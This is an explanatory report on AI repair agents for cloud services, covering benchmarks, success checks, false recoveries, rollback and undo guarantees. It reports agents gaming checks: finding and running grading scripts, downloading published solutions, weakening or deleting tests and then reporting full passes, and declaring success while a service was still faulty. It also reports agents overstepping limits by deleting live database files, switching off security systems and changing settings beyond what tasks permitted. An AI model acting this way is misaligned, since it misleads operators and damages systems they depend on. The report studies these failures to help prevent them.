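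The group then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for this one task. It first learned to imitate successful repairs by a stronger model. In the second stage it practised on injected failures and received a reward for each attempt:

R = success + 0.1 × structure + 0.1 × execution + 0.5 × brevity − 2 × unsafe

The success and unsafe terms are each 0 or 1. The other terms score whether the playbook is well formed, whether its steps ran without errors, and how concisely the model reasoned. If each of those is at most 1, a perfect repair scores 1.7 and the same repair with one unsafe action scores −0.3, so the model is penalized for a dangerous shortcut even when it works. In the third stage, the model learned from cases where its own repair had failed and an engineer had supplied a better one.

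| Share of failures repaired on Online Boutique, a mock shop | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 30% | 21% | 16% |
| After imitating successful repairs | 35% | 24% | 23% |
| After practice with rewards | 87% | 86% | 70% |
| After learning from engineers' corrections | 96% | 90% | 79% |

Training accounted for nearly all the difference in scores, but the first two training stages used MicroRemed, the same benchmark that produced those scores. MicroRemed has only seven types of failure, so the model could have learned a good remedy for each, and the table doesn't show how well it would repair other types.

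MicroRemed produces many of its faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that simulates trouble, for example by loading a processor. Clark and colleagues say that all of its faults come from Chaos Mesh, and object that the only real remedy for such a fault is to stop the tool. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the configuration errors come from editing the files directly, so the objection would apply to at most six of the seven fault types.

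When Zhang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-Plus from querying the running system, its score on MicroRemed fell by less than two points on average. In an experiment on a mobile-network system, summarised by Balasubramanian (2026) in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, access to tools raised the average repair rate from 10.9% to 61.1% over 900 trials. The most likely explanation for the difference is that MicroRemed already gives the model the information it would otherwise have to look up.

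### Newer models and unfinished repairs

Clark and colleagues tested three models that newer ones have since replaced. They mention, without giving the scores, that the vendors of two commercial products released in October 2026, Datadog's Scout 1.0 and Devin Oncall, report SREGym results for their own products.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to recent progress because it ran old and new models on the same tasks. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts per task. Most of the tasks are repairs, such as recovering a hung database node or a damaged disk array, and some run on physical machines. With Claude Code as the agent, Sonnet 4.6 passed every check in 36% of its attempts, Sonnet 5 in 64%, Opus 5 in 72% and Fable 5 in 78%. The tasks differ from SREGym's, so the SREGym results shouldn't be scaled up by the same factor,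 but current models would very likely beat the scores in the first table.

Across all combinations in InfraBench, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks, so the last figure is weak evidence about repairs in general.

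One of the two tasks reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its registered identity. Strong agents restored the service but left the open-incident marker in place. Only one of 54 cleanup checks on this task passed. The omission is small, but it would lead the next engineer or program to treat the incident as ongoing.

To measure risk, Gao and colleagues had a language model review suspicious commands from 515 logged attempts. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Twenty-two were attempts to find or use the benchmark's tests. One agent ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution twice. The other five were more ordinary dangers, including deleting live database files and switching off a security system across seven machines because one of its rules was in the way.

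The 0.16% rate understates the real risk because the review covered only commands selected by an earlier screening. The review also seems to have missed less obvious damage. In one task, the agent must recover a database from a log of recent changes. Opening the database, even just to diagnose the problem, can cause it to absorb and discard the log needed for the repair. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once, while the review flagged destructive file operations in only two.

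Success rates also depend on how many tries a benchmark allows. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, report that their system solved 66.3% of the 86 tasks in AIOpsLab, an older benchmark that includes detecting and locating faults as well as repairing them. They counted a task as solved if any one of five runs succeeded. A system with a one-in-five chance on every task would score about the same:

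1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

On 63 of the tasks, an untrained version of the system solved 34% in a single run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41%. The single-run rate is the relevant one for a live service, because a second attempt starts from whatever state the first left the service in.

### What operators report

Companies that run repair agents on real failures have far more cases than any benchmark. ByteDance's LogSage handled 1,070,613 failed builds for 36,845 users in the year to May 2025. Xu and colleagues report that its end-to-end precision rose from 61% to 88.89% in manual reviews of test and live cases during early deployment.

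The LogSage paper reports an end-to-end precision of 88.89% but doesn't define the term. Precision normally means the share of a system's answers that are correct, which leaves out the cases where it gave no answer. A reviewer might also have counted a sound suggestion as correct without checking that the build then passed. So the 88.89% can't be read as the share of failed builds that LogSage repaired. In most weeks, more than 5,000 people used LogSage, which is better evidence that engineers found it useful.

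Other companies publish figures for time saved, which is a less direct measure of success. Salesforce says that its agents cut response time for its most common incidents by about 70% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues report a similar saving of 76% to 81% on three production services, based on times engineers recorded with and without the trained model. People may still have done part of the work in both cases, and neither figure measures how many repairs failed.

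Antimetal (2026), which sells a repair agent, says that it "resolved" 76% of its own production errors in one day, based on a drop in logged error messages from about 3,000 a day to 720. Fixing a single bug that wrote 2,280 messages a day would be enough to cause that drop. The volume stayed low for the next 30 days, which suggests that the fixes lasted.

None of these headline figures counts the repairs that caused a new fault, and all of them come from the organisation that built or sells the system. In Balasubramanian's review of studies on cloud reliability, every report of a language-model agent in production also came from the operator that had built it, and nobody had independently repeated the results. He worked mainly from abstracts and used a language model for much of the screening, so he may have missed exceptions.

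Even if the operators' numbers are accurate, they would probably be higher than SREGym's, because real failures repeat. Xu and colleagues say that many failed builds follow recurring patterns, and LogSage looks up how engineers fixed earlier failures. Benchmarks give a rare failure the same weight as a common one. Suppose that 95 of every 100 failures at a company are familiar, and that its agent repairs 90% of those but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate would be 86.5%, even though it fails to repair four out of five unfamiliar failures.

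## How can the system know that a repair worked?

A benchmark can test a repair directly because its own code created the fault. On a live service, nobody knows the fault in advance, so a repair loop has to rely on symptoms. Its success check, the test or tests for whether a repair worked, is often just a request that returns a success code. A false recovery occurs when the check passes but the service is still faulty or the repair has damaged something.

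### What a success code leaves out

If the booking site's front page loads again after a repair, the program is running and visitors can reach it. But the site may still show wrong prices, lose new bookings, or crash again in ten minutes. The agent may also have switched off the login check to get rid of an error.

Automatic repair can make wrong data harder to spot. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested code that detects and corrects false counts from a search tool. When part of the data was missing, the tool alone gave a wrong count in 20 of 36 tasks. With automatic repair, the count was wrong in 34 of the 36 and carried a "verified" label. The same repair corrected every count under a different fault, so the label did not distinguish correct counts from wrong ones.

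A single successful write to a database is also weak evidence that a repair worked. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repairs on live test systems, includes a task that no agent could solve because an outside program re-created a database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after trying a write that happened to succeed just before the fault came back.

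Security faults can survive a repair unnoticed. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which a "notable share" of model-written fixes to infrastructure settings passed both configuration checks and security scans without removing the security problem.

An agent can also pass by changing the test. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent repairing automated tests replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that accepts almost any value. In another case it deleted a test it couldn't fix and reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. On the booking site, an agent could do the same by taking the payment page off the list of monitored pages. The owner can prevent that by keeping the success check in the supervisor, where the agent cannot edit it. But the check must also test that customers can pay, because the agent could still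 end the payment errors by switching off payments.

### Eight tasks that a restart could pass

The clearest demonstration that an alert can clear without a repair comes from ITBench, an older benchmark that also runs live test systems. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran their repair agent on 18 ITBench tasks that required it to end a failure. In eight of them, the agent exploited a weakness in the benchmark by restarting the failing components one by one. According to Clark and colleagues, a generic restart loop passes these eight tasks by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

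In Chen and colleagues' slightly different account, ITBench's fault-creating program no longer recognised the component after a restart, so the fault didn't return. The test system recovered only because of this quirk in the test. They acknowledge that restarts may not work on lasting faults such as wrong settings or broken hardware. With GPT-4o, their agent passed nine of the 18 tasks, and most of those passes seem to come from the quirk.

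Later benchmarks closed the gap. SREGym hides the programs that create faults from the agent and tests the state of the live system instead of its alerts. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) normally credits a repair only if the agent acted on an affected service and the symptom then disappeared and stayed away. This has to happen before the benchmark removes the fault itself. Under this rule, no agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. The agents had little time, because each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and about six were active at once. But they also attempted few repairs, and most agents rarely found the cause.

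Incident-Arena tests repairs more thoroughly. After the agent finishes, the benchmark monitors the service for three minutes under continued traffic. It also restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. Fu and colleagues analysed 1,948 failed runs. In 782 of them the repair did not survive the restart or the next trigger, and in 756 the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits. Some runs failed in both ways.

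The agent carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of them passed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for instance while a queue of delayed work was still draining. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often because it kept changing settings after it had fixed the fault. Some of these changes might not have harmed users on a live service, so not every failure here would count as a false recovery.

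### How many passing repairs are real?

The value of a pass depends on how good the repairs are as well as on the check. Suppose that 60% of an agent's repairs are real, meaning that the fault is gone and nothing else is damaged. The check passes 98% of real repairs and 25% of failed ones. Then:

real repairs that pass = 0.60 × 0.98 = 58.8% of attempts

failed repairs that pass = 0.40 × 0.25 = 10.0% of attempts

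share of passing repairs that are real = 58.8 / (58.8 + 10.0) = 85.5%

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a form of the same calculation that is easier to do mentally. A pass multiplies the odds that a repair is real by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 0.98 / 0.25 = 3.92. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, before the check and 5.88 to 1 after a pass.

In the remaining 31.2% of incidents, the check fails and the loop tries again. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for choosing among several candidate answers with an imperfect check. It also fits a loop that stops at the first pass:

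share of incidents with a real recovery = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is real and passes (0.588), s is the chance that it passes at all (0.688), and N is the number of attempts allowed.

| Attempts allowed | Real recovery | False recovery | Still no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 10.0% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 82.9% | 14.1% | 3.0% |
| No limit | 85.5% | 14.5% | 0% |

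Retrying produces many more real recoveries but also raises false recoveries from 10% to about 14.5% of incidents. The loop's own records would show a 100% success rate.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that each has the same 60% chance whatever happened before. This overestimates the chance of success, because some failures are much harder to repair than others. Iyengar gives the example of a model that answered mathematics problems correctly 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced a correct answer to 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

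*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones. Suppose three quarters of incidents are easy, with an 80% chance of repair per attempt, and the agent can never repair the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 60%, and the first attempt still gives 10% false recoveries. False recoveries rise to 18.9% with three attempts and 29.5% with no limit, because every hard incident eventually passes the check by mistake.

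Whether a repair attempt succeeds also depends on the state earlier attempts left behind. On 13 tasks from AIOpsLab, Chen and colleagues' agent solved two with a single attempt and three when it could retry from the state the last attempt left. It solved nine when it undid each failed attempt before retrying.

In the original example, improving the check prevents more false recoveries than improving the agent. If 80% of the agent's repairs worked instead of 60%, unlimited retries would still end in false recovery in 6.0% of incidents. With the original agent, a check that passed only 5% of failed repairs would reduce that to 3.4%, even if it also rejected 5% of successful repairs.

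### Stronger checks and their costs

Chen and colleagues' agent stops only when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy. At the booking site, requesting the front page would reveal the wrong port, 8000, which a check of component health alone would miss.

If three checks each passed 25% of failed repairs and their errors were unrelated, only 1.6% of failed repairs would pass all three. In practice, the checks often miss the same faults. For example, a site that charges the wrong price can pass all three. Language models used as judges have the same weakness. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight model judges. Each extra check also blocks some successful repairs, so three checks that each reject 2% of them would together reject up to 6%.

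Replaying the failed request checks the repair against the original fault. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which the repair agent's prompt instructs it to find a small test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. The failure must match the original error in type and place, and if the agent has no such test, it must report the fix as unverified. Nothing enforces these instructions. At the booking site, ordinary code could enforce them by running the program's configuration test on the old and new files and requiring an error on line 12 of the old one.

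Fu and colleagues apply the same idea to the success check. For every task, the check has to pass after the reference repair and fail if nothing is done. An owner can test the second condition with little effort by breaking a test copy of the service and seeing whether the check fails. Replay is harder for an overload, which no single request causes. It is also risky for requests that change something, since replaying a booking could charge the customer twice.

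A loop can also try the repair on a copy of the service, or on a small share of its traffic. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, recommend going through these stages in order:

1. Replay recorded requests or simulate them.
2. Send copies of live requests to the new version without showing users its answers.
3. Let a small group of users try it, which engineers call a canary release.
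4. Extend it gradually to everyone, with health checks and a tested rollback.

Running a copy of the service for testing costs money, and the copy rarely has all the live data. A canary test, which sends a small share of live traffic to the repaired version, needs enough traffic to reveal the fault. If a site gets 10,000 requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the repaired version, that version handles 100 requests an hour. A fault that affects one request in 200 would have only a 39% chance of appearing in the first hour. If the service is completely down, everyone not sent to the repaired version remains without service during the test.

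No single waiting period is right for detecting a relapse after every kind of fault. Three minutes would expose many crash loops, but not a program that slowly runs out of memory or a nightly job that fails at 2 a.m. The repair system can still let users back in at once, record the recovery as provisional, and keep the old configuration until the risky period has passed.

The last kind of check looks for damage elsewhere. In 448 of the failures in Incident-Arena, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. In 261 of the 439 cases with a detailed record, the change was in a different part of the system from the fault. In SRE-Marathon, up to 35% of one agent's actions fell outside the affected services. Tian and colleagues also compared each run with one in which no agent acted. In the worst case, users suffered about 50% more errors and delays with the agent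 than without it.

Settings are easy to compare with a saved copy. At the booking site, exactly one line should differ. Live data is harder to check because customers keep changing it while the repair runs. The owner has to write rules that should always hold, for example that no paid booking disappears, and the check will miss any damage those rules don't cover.

### When an action works but the tool reports an error

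A check can also wrongly report failure. Suppose that after an outage the agent resends 40 booking confirmations. The mail service sends them, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout. If the agent retries, 40 customers get a second email. The same mistake with refunds would cost money.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts fixed code between the agent and its tools to prevent this. After an unclear error, the code waits and then checks whether the action took effect. The check can return yes, no or unknown, and the code retries only after a no. It also gives each request an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore repeats.

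A test of verification before retry used 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, agents that retried without checking first repeated an action in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. When agents checked before retrying, both figures fell to 20%. The success rate rose from 64% to 100% on the customer task and from 96% to 100% on the invoice task.

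The 100% success rate on the customer task should be interpreted cautiously because agents repeated an action in a fifth of those runs. The written success condition covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, so an agent could apparently pass after sending two. The comparison with the baseline agents also combines two changes, because their instructions prohibited idempotency keys.

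A separate test on the customer task, at a medium fault level, suggests that looking up the result matters more than retrying.

| Method | Task success | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without looking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Look, never retry | about 80% | 20% |
| Look, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

The gap between the last two methods is small and may be due to chance. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues note that every retry is another opportunity for a tool to fail. Their method also depends on being able to look up the result. Some services show a change only after a delay, so a check made too early finds no change and triggers the duplicate it was meant to prevent.

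### Can testing before release ever be enough?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that the system cannot know that a repair worked, because a test checks only whether a program meets the written requirements under an assumed model of the world. The written requirements may differ from what people want (the requirement gap), and the assumed world may differ from the real one (the model gap). Even a mathematical proof leaves both gaps open, because it covers only the written requirements and the assumed world.

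In their main example, an AI optimiser was supposed to speed up a program for storing data. It made the program about six times faster by having it no longer store the values users gave it. The benchmark used predictable values, so the new version kept only a seed, a starting number from which it recalculated each value on request. This would not work for real users, whose data is not predictable, but nobody had written down that a storage program must keep whatever users give it.

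Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify these gaps as closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, so no list of requirements is reliably complete, and any description of the world, however detailed, is a model that may leave something out. They allow exceptions for tightly limited problems. Engineers can check every possible input to a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, because there are only 65,536 pairs, though these checks don't cover its power use or its behaviour when hot.

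The ITBench result fits this account well. The written requirement amounted to clearing the alert, and the test environment included faults that disappeared after a restart.

A repair loop, however, normally tests the repair on the live service, with real data and real users. This removes much of the model gap under current conditions, but not under later ones. The requirement gap remains. For example, even on the real site, a request for the front page doesn't show whether bookings have been lost.

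Krentsel and colleagues' argument is also about certainty, which few owners need. It includes no estimate of how often tests accept bad repairs, and ordinary omissions cause many of the false recoveries that researchers have measured. Incident-Arena caught its failures with checks written in advance, such as restarting the service once more. Most owners could add that check long before reaching the limits described in that argument.

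Real-world use is also a poor test of a repair if nobody checks the results. A lost booking may be discovered only when the guest arrives at the hotel. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the assumptions behind each release and limiting how many users a change can reach at first. This works if the loop can still undo the repair when the failure is discovered, but by then the repair may already have caused harm, such as paying a refund twice.

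## What can a rollback restore, and what can it not?

A rollback can restore whatever the system recorded before a change, if the record survives and the system can still write to the place the record came from. It can therefore usually restore settings. It can only partly restore customers' data, because people keep adding to it, and it can't undo an email or a payment that has already gone out.

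Suppose the repair agent at the booking site corrects the port at 9:20. It also switches off a discount in the configuration file, deletes a folder of unfinished bookings that it assumes is junk, and emails 40 customers to say their bookings have failed. By the time the owner notices at 10:00, 25 people have booked at full price.

### Four ways to go back

Engineers have four methods for undoing such a repair, and each leaves the owner with different problems.

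| Method | What it needs | What it brings back here | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the configuration file | A saved copy of the file | The discount, and the old port 3000 | The missing folder, the emails, 25 wrong prices |
| Reverse the recorded actions one by one | A record of what each action replaced | The discount, and the folder if the agent only moved it | The emails, 25 wrong prices |
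| Restore a snapshot | A copy of the whole disk from before 9:20 | The discount and the folder | The emails, and 25 customers whose bookings have vanished |
| Compensate | A further action that makes up for the harm | Nothing, but the owner can send refunds and corrections | 40 people have still read the first email |

Reversing all the agent's actions would also set the port back to 80800, the value the agent found, and the site would go down again. Restoring the known-good configuration would return the service to a state from before the failure, but it would also undo the engineer's change.

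The order in which edits are undone also matters. If the agent first replaced 80800 with 8000 and then 8000 with 8800, its record holds 80800 for the first edit and 8000 for the second. Undoing the newest edit first restores the original value, 80800. Undoing the oldest first ends at 8000, the value left by the first edit.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, introduced a system-wide undo for administrators. They built it for an email server, and they wanted to avoid losing the data that arrives between a snapshot and its restoration. Their method has three steps:

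1. Rewind: the system restores a snapshot of everything on disk, including the operating system.
2. Repair: the administrator makes any change she likes.
3. Replay: the system repeats what users have done since the snapshot.

Replay is possible because a proxy in front of the server records each request as an intention, such as "delete this message", rather than as a change to the disk. Repeating the requests lets the repaired software handle them correctly, whereas reapplying the old disk changes would overwrite the repair with the damage. At the booking site, the system would process the 25 bookings again, this time with the discount.

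Rewinding works on the raw disk. Brown and Patterson chose this approach because it requires no knowledge of what went wrong, so it undoes unfamiliar kinds of damage too.

Replay can change results that users have already seen. If the administrator has repaired a spam filter, a message that someone read this morning may be gone after the replay. Brown and Patterson accept differences that nobody has seen, but if a user has already seen the old result, their system runs a compensation that a programmer wrote for that application. So even their undo needs the fourth method for anything that has reached the outside world.

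The prototype slowed the email server only slightly and could keep days or weeks of requests on a single disk. Email suits the method well, since all requests pass through a few standard protocols. A service that calls a dozen other companies' systems would be much harder to rewind, because its owner has no snapshots of those systems.

### How Stratus decides when to undo

Chen and colleagues presented Stratus, one of the agents in the SREGym tests, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Stratus has a rule for when to undo its recorded actions, and it reverses them one by one. They call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression, meaning that the agent should not leave a system worse than it found it, even if the repair fails.

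Stratus has four agents. The detection agent detects the failure, and the diagnosis agent looks for its location and cause. The mitigation agent plans and runs a repair, and the undo agent reverses the repair if it made things worse. Fixed code controls which agent runs when.

To judge whether matters are worse, the system gives each state s a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts and |V| is the number of violated service-level agreements, which are promises to customers about such things as response time. |L| is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each of these counts. A complete outage has infinite severity.

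Before a repair, the mitigation agent records the state. It runs the whole repair and then compares the scores:

keep the repair if μ(after) ≤ μ(before); otherwise undo it

The guarantee rests on three assumptions, which Chen and colleagues try to enforce with ordinary code.

1. One writer: only one agent at a time can change the system. A lock ensures this, and the detection and diagnosis agents can run only commands that read.
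2. Exact undo: the undo agent can restore precisely the state from before the repair. Stratus therefore rejects commands that it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. It moves a file to a backup disk, for example, where the model asked to delete it.
3. Bounded length: a repair contains at most 20 commands. In tests with different limits, extra steps brought little improvement beyond about 15.

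The undo agent works back through a stack of recorded states, newest first, so it doesn't need to use judgement. Undoing changes is fairly easy on Kubernetes, which keeps adjusting the running system to match a written description. Once the agent restores the old description, Kubernetes rebuilds the system to match it.

Stratus also blocks commands that wait for typed input. Without that block, about one in ten of GPT-4o's commands would have hung, and the repair would have stopped halfway.

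From the three assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity never exceeds its starting value b when no repair is under way. Severity starts at b. Suppose that it is at most b at some later moment. There are three possible next steps. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same. If the system keeps a repair, the rule has ensured that severity did not rise. If the system undoes a repair, exact undo restores the earlier state, whose severity was at most b. Severity is therefore still at most b after any of these steps.

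Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented scores:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Install a patched program | 15, 22, 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Install a bad image | 15, 24, 30 | Undo | 15 |

An image is the packaged copy of a program from which Kubernetes starts containers. In the last row, the mitigation agent shuts down all copies of the program, switches to a bad image and starts three new copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because severity is now higher than it was at the start, the undo agent restores the old image and number of copies, and severity returns to 15. The original fault is still there, and the mitigation agent can try something else.

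The other two rows show why the rule applies only at the end of a repair. Moving work off a machine reduces capacity before it helps, so a rule against any increase along the way would have blocked a good repair at 18.

### What undo added to the success rate

Chen and colleagues measured the gain from undo on AIOpsLab, mentioned earlier, by testing Stratus with parts removed. They repeated the comparison on ITBench, again with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

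| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab, 13 tasks | Average time on AIOpsLab | ITBench, 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt, then retry | 69.2% | 812 seconds | 50% |
| Retry from wherever the last attempt ended | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 73 seconds | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo took longer than retrying with it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to each failed repair damaging the system further, so that the next one starts from a harder problem. The full version retried at least once on more than 80% of the tasks and five or more times on over 30%, with a limit of nine retries.

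Undo made no difference on ITBench. Eight of the nine tasks Stratus solved there were the ones a restart could pass, and a restart leaves little to reverse. Many of the agent's other changes were mistakes it could spot and correct on the next try, such as telling Kubernetes to use an image whose name the model had made up. Undo seems to help when failed attempts leave lasting damage that the agent does not recognise as its own.

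The AIOpsLab result is large, but it comes from only 13 tasks and depends on the model's temperature, which sets how random its output is. When Chen and colleagues ran the full version at other temperatures, success fell to between 33% and 56%, still above the 23% for retries without undo at the best temperature. A newer model makes fewer bad attempts, so undo would probably add less to its success rate, though a bad attempt would do just as much damage.

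### Where the guarantee stops

The proof is valid, but it shows less than "the agent can't make things worse". When the booking site is in a crash loop, it is completely unavailable, so the starting severity b is infinite. No state can have a higher severity, so any repair that brings the site back in some form passes the rule. The guarantee therefore rules out no outcome in the situation where an owner is most likely to call the agent.

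It also applies only between repairs. In the bad-image example, severity "returns to 15" as far as the other agents can see, but users experienced severity levels of 24 and 30 before that. The limit of 20 commands doesn't cap how long users wait, because a single command can take a second or half an hour.

The proof assumes that the system doesn't change while an agent is reading its state. On a live service, a disk can fill up or traffic can rise during the diagnosis, which increases severity even though no agent has changed anything. The lock can't prevent this because it restricts only Stratus's own agents. Outside changes can also distort the decision to keep or undo a repair. The system may undo a good repair because traffic surged during it and raised the score, or keep a bad one because a surge happened to end during it.

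Then there is harm that μ does not count. Say that the weights are 1 for an alert, 3 for a violated agreement and 2 for an unhealthy machine, and that the service starts with four alerts, two violations and one unhealthy machine. The agent silences three of the alerts and causes one more violation:

before: 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12

after: 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 12

The system keeps the change because the score has not risen, even though users are worse off and the engineers have lost three warnings. Deleted bookings would not affect the score unless they set off an alert. This weakness of success checks has a further consequence here, because the system also uses the check to decide whether to undo the change.

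The rule keeps a repair that leaves severity unchanged, so useless changes can pile up. In the AIOpsLab trials, the agent apparently went further than the rule requires and returned to the original state after every failed attempt, which is safer. Chen and colleagues warn that, without undo, faults such as wrong settings can build up unnoticed because they do not immediately raise an alert. But undo does not remove such a fault if it is part of a repair that passes.

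Exact undo is the hardest of the three assumptions to meet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo cannot be achieved for data inside applications or interactions with outside systems, and that their list of forbidden commands may miss some destructive ones. Restoring a Kubernetes description resets the number of copies and the image, but it does not undo what a faulty program wrote to the database in the meantime.

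A rollback can restore a file's contents correctly but give the file the wrong permissions. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53856* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, OpenClaw 2026.4.23 restored its configuration file with permissions that were too broad, which allowed other users of a shared machine to read it. Comparing the file's contents before and after would not have revealed the problem.

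### Changes that stop halfway

Stratus either finishes a repair or reverses it. When the agent works through another company's system, a change can also stop partway, or succeed without the agent learning of it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recover from such interruptions.

The tasks are ordinary business jobs, such as renewing a subscription or changing the structure of a database. The benchmark runs each one twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. This separates agents that cannot do the job from agents that cannot recover:

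recovery rate = runs that succeed both with and without the fault / runs that succeed without the fault

Sah and colleagues used two small Llama models in their main study, then repeated it with two more recent models on the 12 tasks they had kept back for testing. Without faults, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of runs and GLM-5.2 completed 78%. In the runs with a fault, the change took effect but the confirmation never arrived. When the agent simply retried, the recovery rate was 21% for Gemini and 22% for GLM. Gemini repeated an action in 66% of all its runs and GLM in 51%.

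Much of this comes from the retry method and the services, so better reasoning by the model would not necessarily help. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise repeated requests by an identifier, the recovery rate rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. OpenClaw takes a similar precaution when it resumes interrupted work, making up to three retries under one identifier. If the record of the work ends at an unsafe point, it asks the user to send the request again.

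An identifier is no help when a change stops partway. Four of the tasks could be interrupted at all three points, and the two models' combined recovery rates on them were as follows:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local journal, then retry | 77% | 0% | 46% |
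| Check the result, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Before the change begins, there is nothing to undo and a retry is safe. When a failure occurred during the change, three of the four methods never recovered. The fourth method's 26% recovery rate comes entirely from one task, in which the agent was moving a service to a new version in the cloud. A check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent went straight to redirecting traffic and succeeded in every run.

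Checking failed on the other three tasks for different reasons. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, had left a lock file behind and would not work until someone removed it. In the storage task, the check could not detect a partial upload, so the agent uploaded the data again. In the database task, a half-created table did not match the database's own list of tables. Sah and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a permitted action that cleans up, as well as a way to find out what happened.

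The journal in the table is a cut-down version of a tool that the same researchers developed for recoverable agents. It recorded what the agent had attempted, but it could not query the remote service and had no prepared action to reverse each change, so it fell back on retrying.

UndoBench measures recovery without much undo. Sah and colleagues left out restoring snapshots because nobody outside a payment company can take a snapshot of its systems, and they left out compensation because the tasks came with no prepared reverse actions. They classify effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Nine of the 12 test tasks have compensatable effects, so a system with good reverse actions could do much better.

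The percentages are also uncertain. With only 12 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 21% runs from 3% to 44%. Neither model is among the strongest available. Three methods failed on half-finished changes in all of more than 900 runs, which is harder to attribute to chance, though those runs covered only four tasks.

A repair loop can avoid some of these cases by preparing each step before it runs. For the booking site, the program could write the new configuration to a separate file, test it, and replace the old file in one operation. If the machine loses power, it will have either the old file or the new one. The owner has to decide in advance how to compensate for a mistaken refund, and if there is no acceptable way, the agent should not send refunds by itself.

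### When a configuration counts as known-good

The simplest fallback is still to restore a saved configuration, and its value depends on how the copy came to be marked as trusted. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration* documentation page, the gateway saves a trusted copy after each successful start.

A successful start is weak evidence that a configuration works. If the booking site used that test alone, a file with port 8000 would become the known-good configuration. The loop would overwrite the last file that worked for visitors, and the next fallback would restore the wrong port. The supervisor should label a copy as known-good only after the outside check of the front page passes, and it should keep several older copies.

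OpenClaw runs additional checks before it labels a configuration file trustworthy. It rejects a file that contains a placeholder such as "[redacted]" where a password should be. Some tools hide passwords when they display a configuration, and an agent that saved the displayed version would overwrite the real ones. The gateway also keeps its old copy if the new file is suspiciously smaller. If a faulty edit deletes most of the settings and someone later makes a small, valid change to what remains, the shortened file still doesn't replace the old copy, so the repair command can restore the full version.

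A copy that was good when the gateway saved it can go out of date. If the owner removes a former employee's access on Tuesday and the loop restores Monday's file on Wednesday, the employee has access again. OSV's *GHSA-3pm9-5j7m-59vc* describes a related flaw in OpenClaw. Versions up to 2026.3.28 treated an emptied list of settings as a missing one and could refill it from an old file at the next start, restoring settings for the messaging service Tlon that the owner had revoked. The fault was in an upgrade step, but a rollback to an old file would have the same effect by design.

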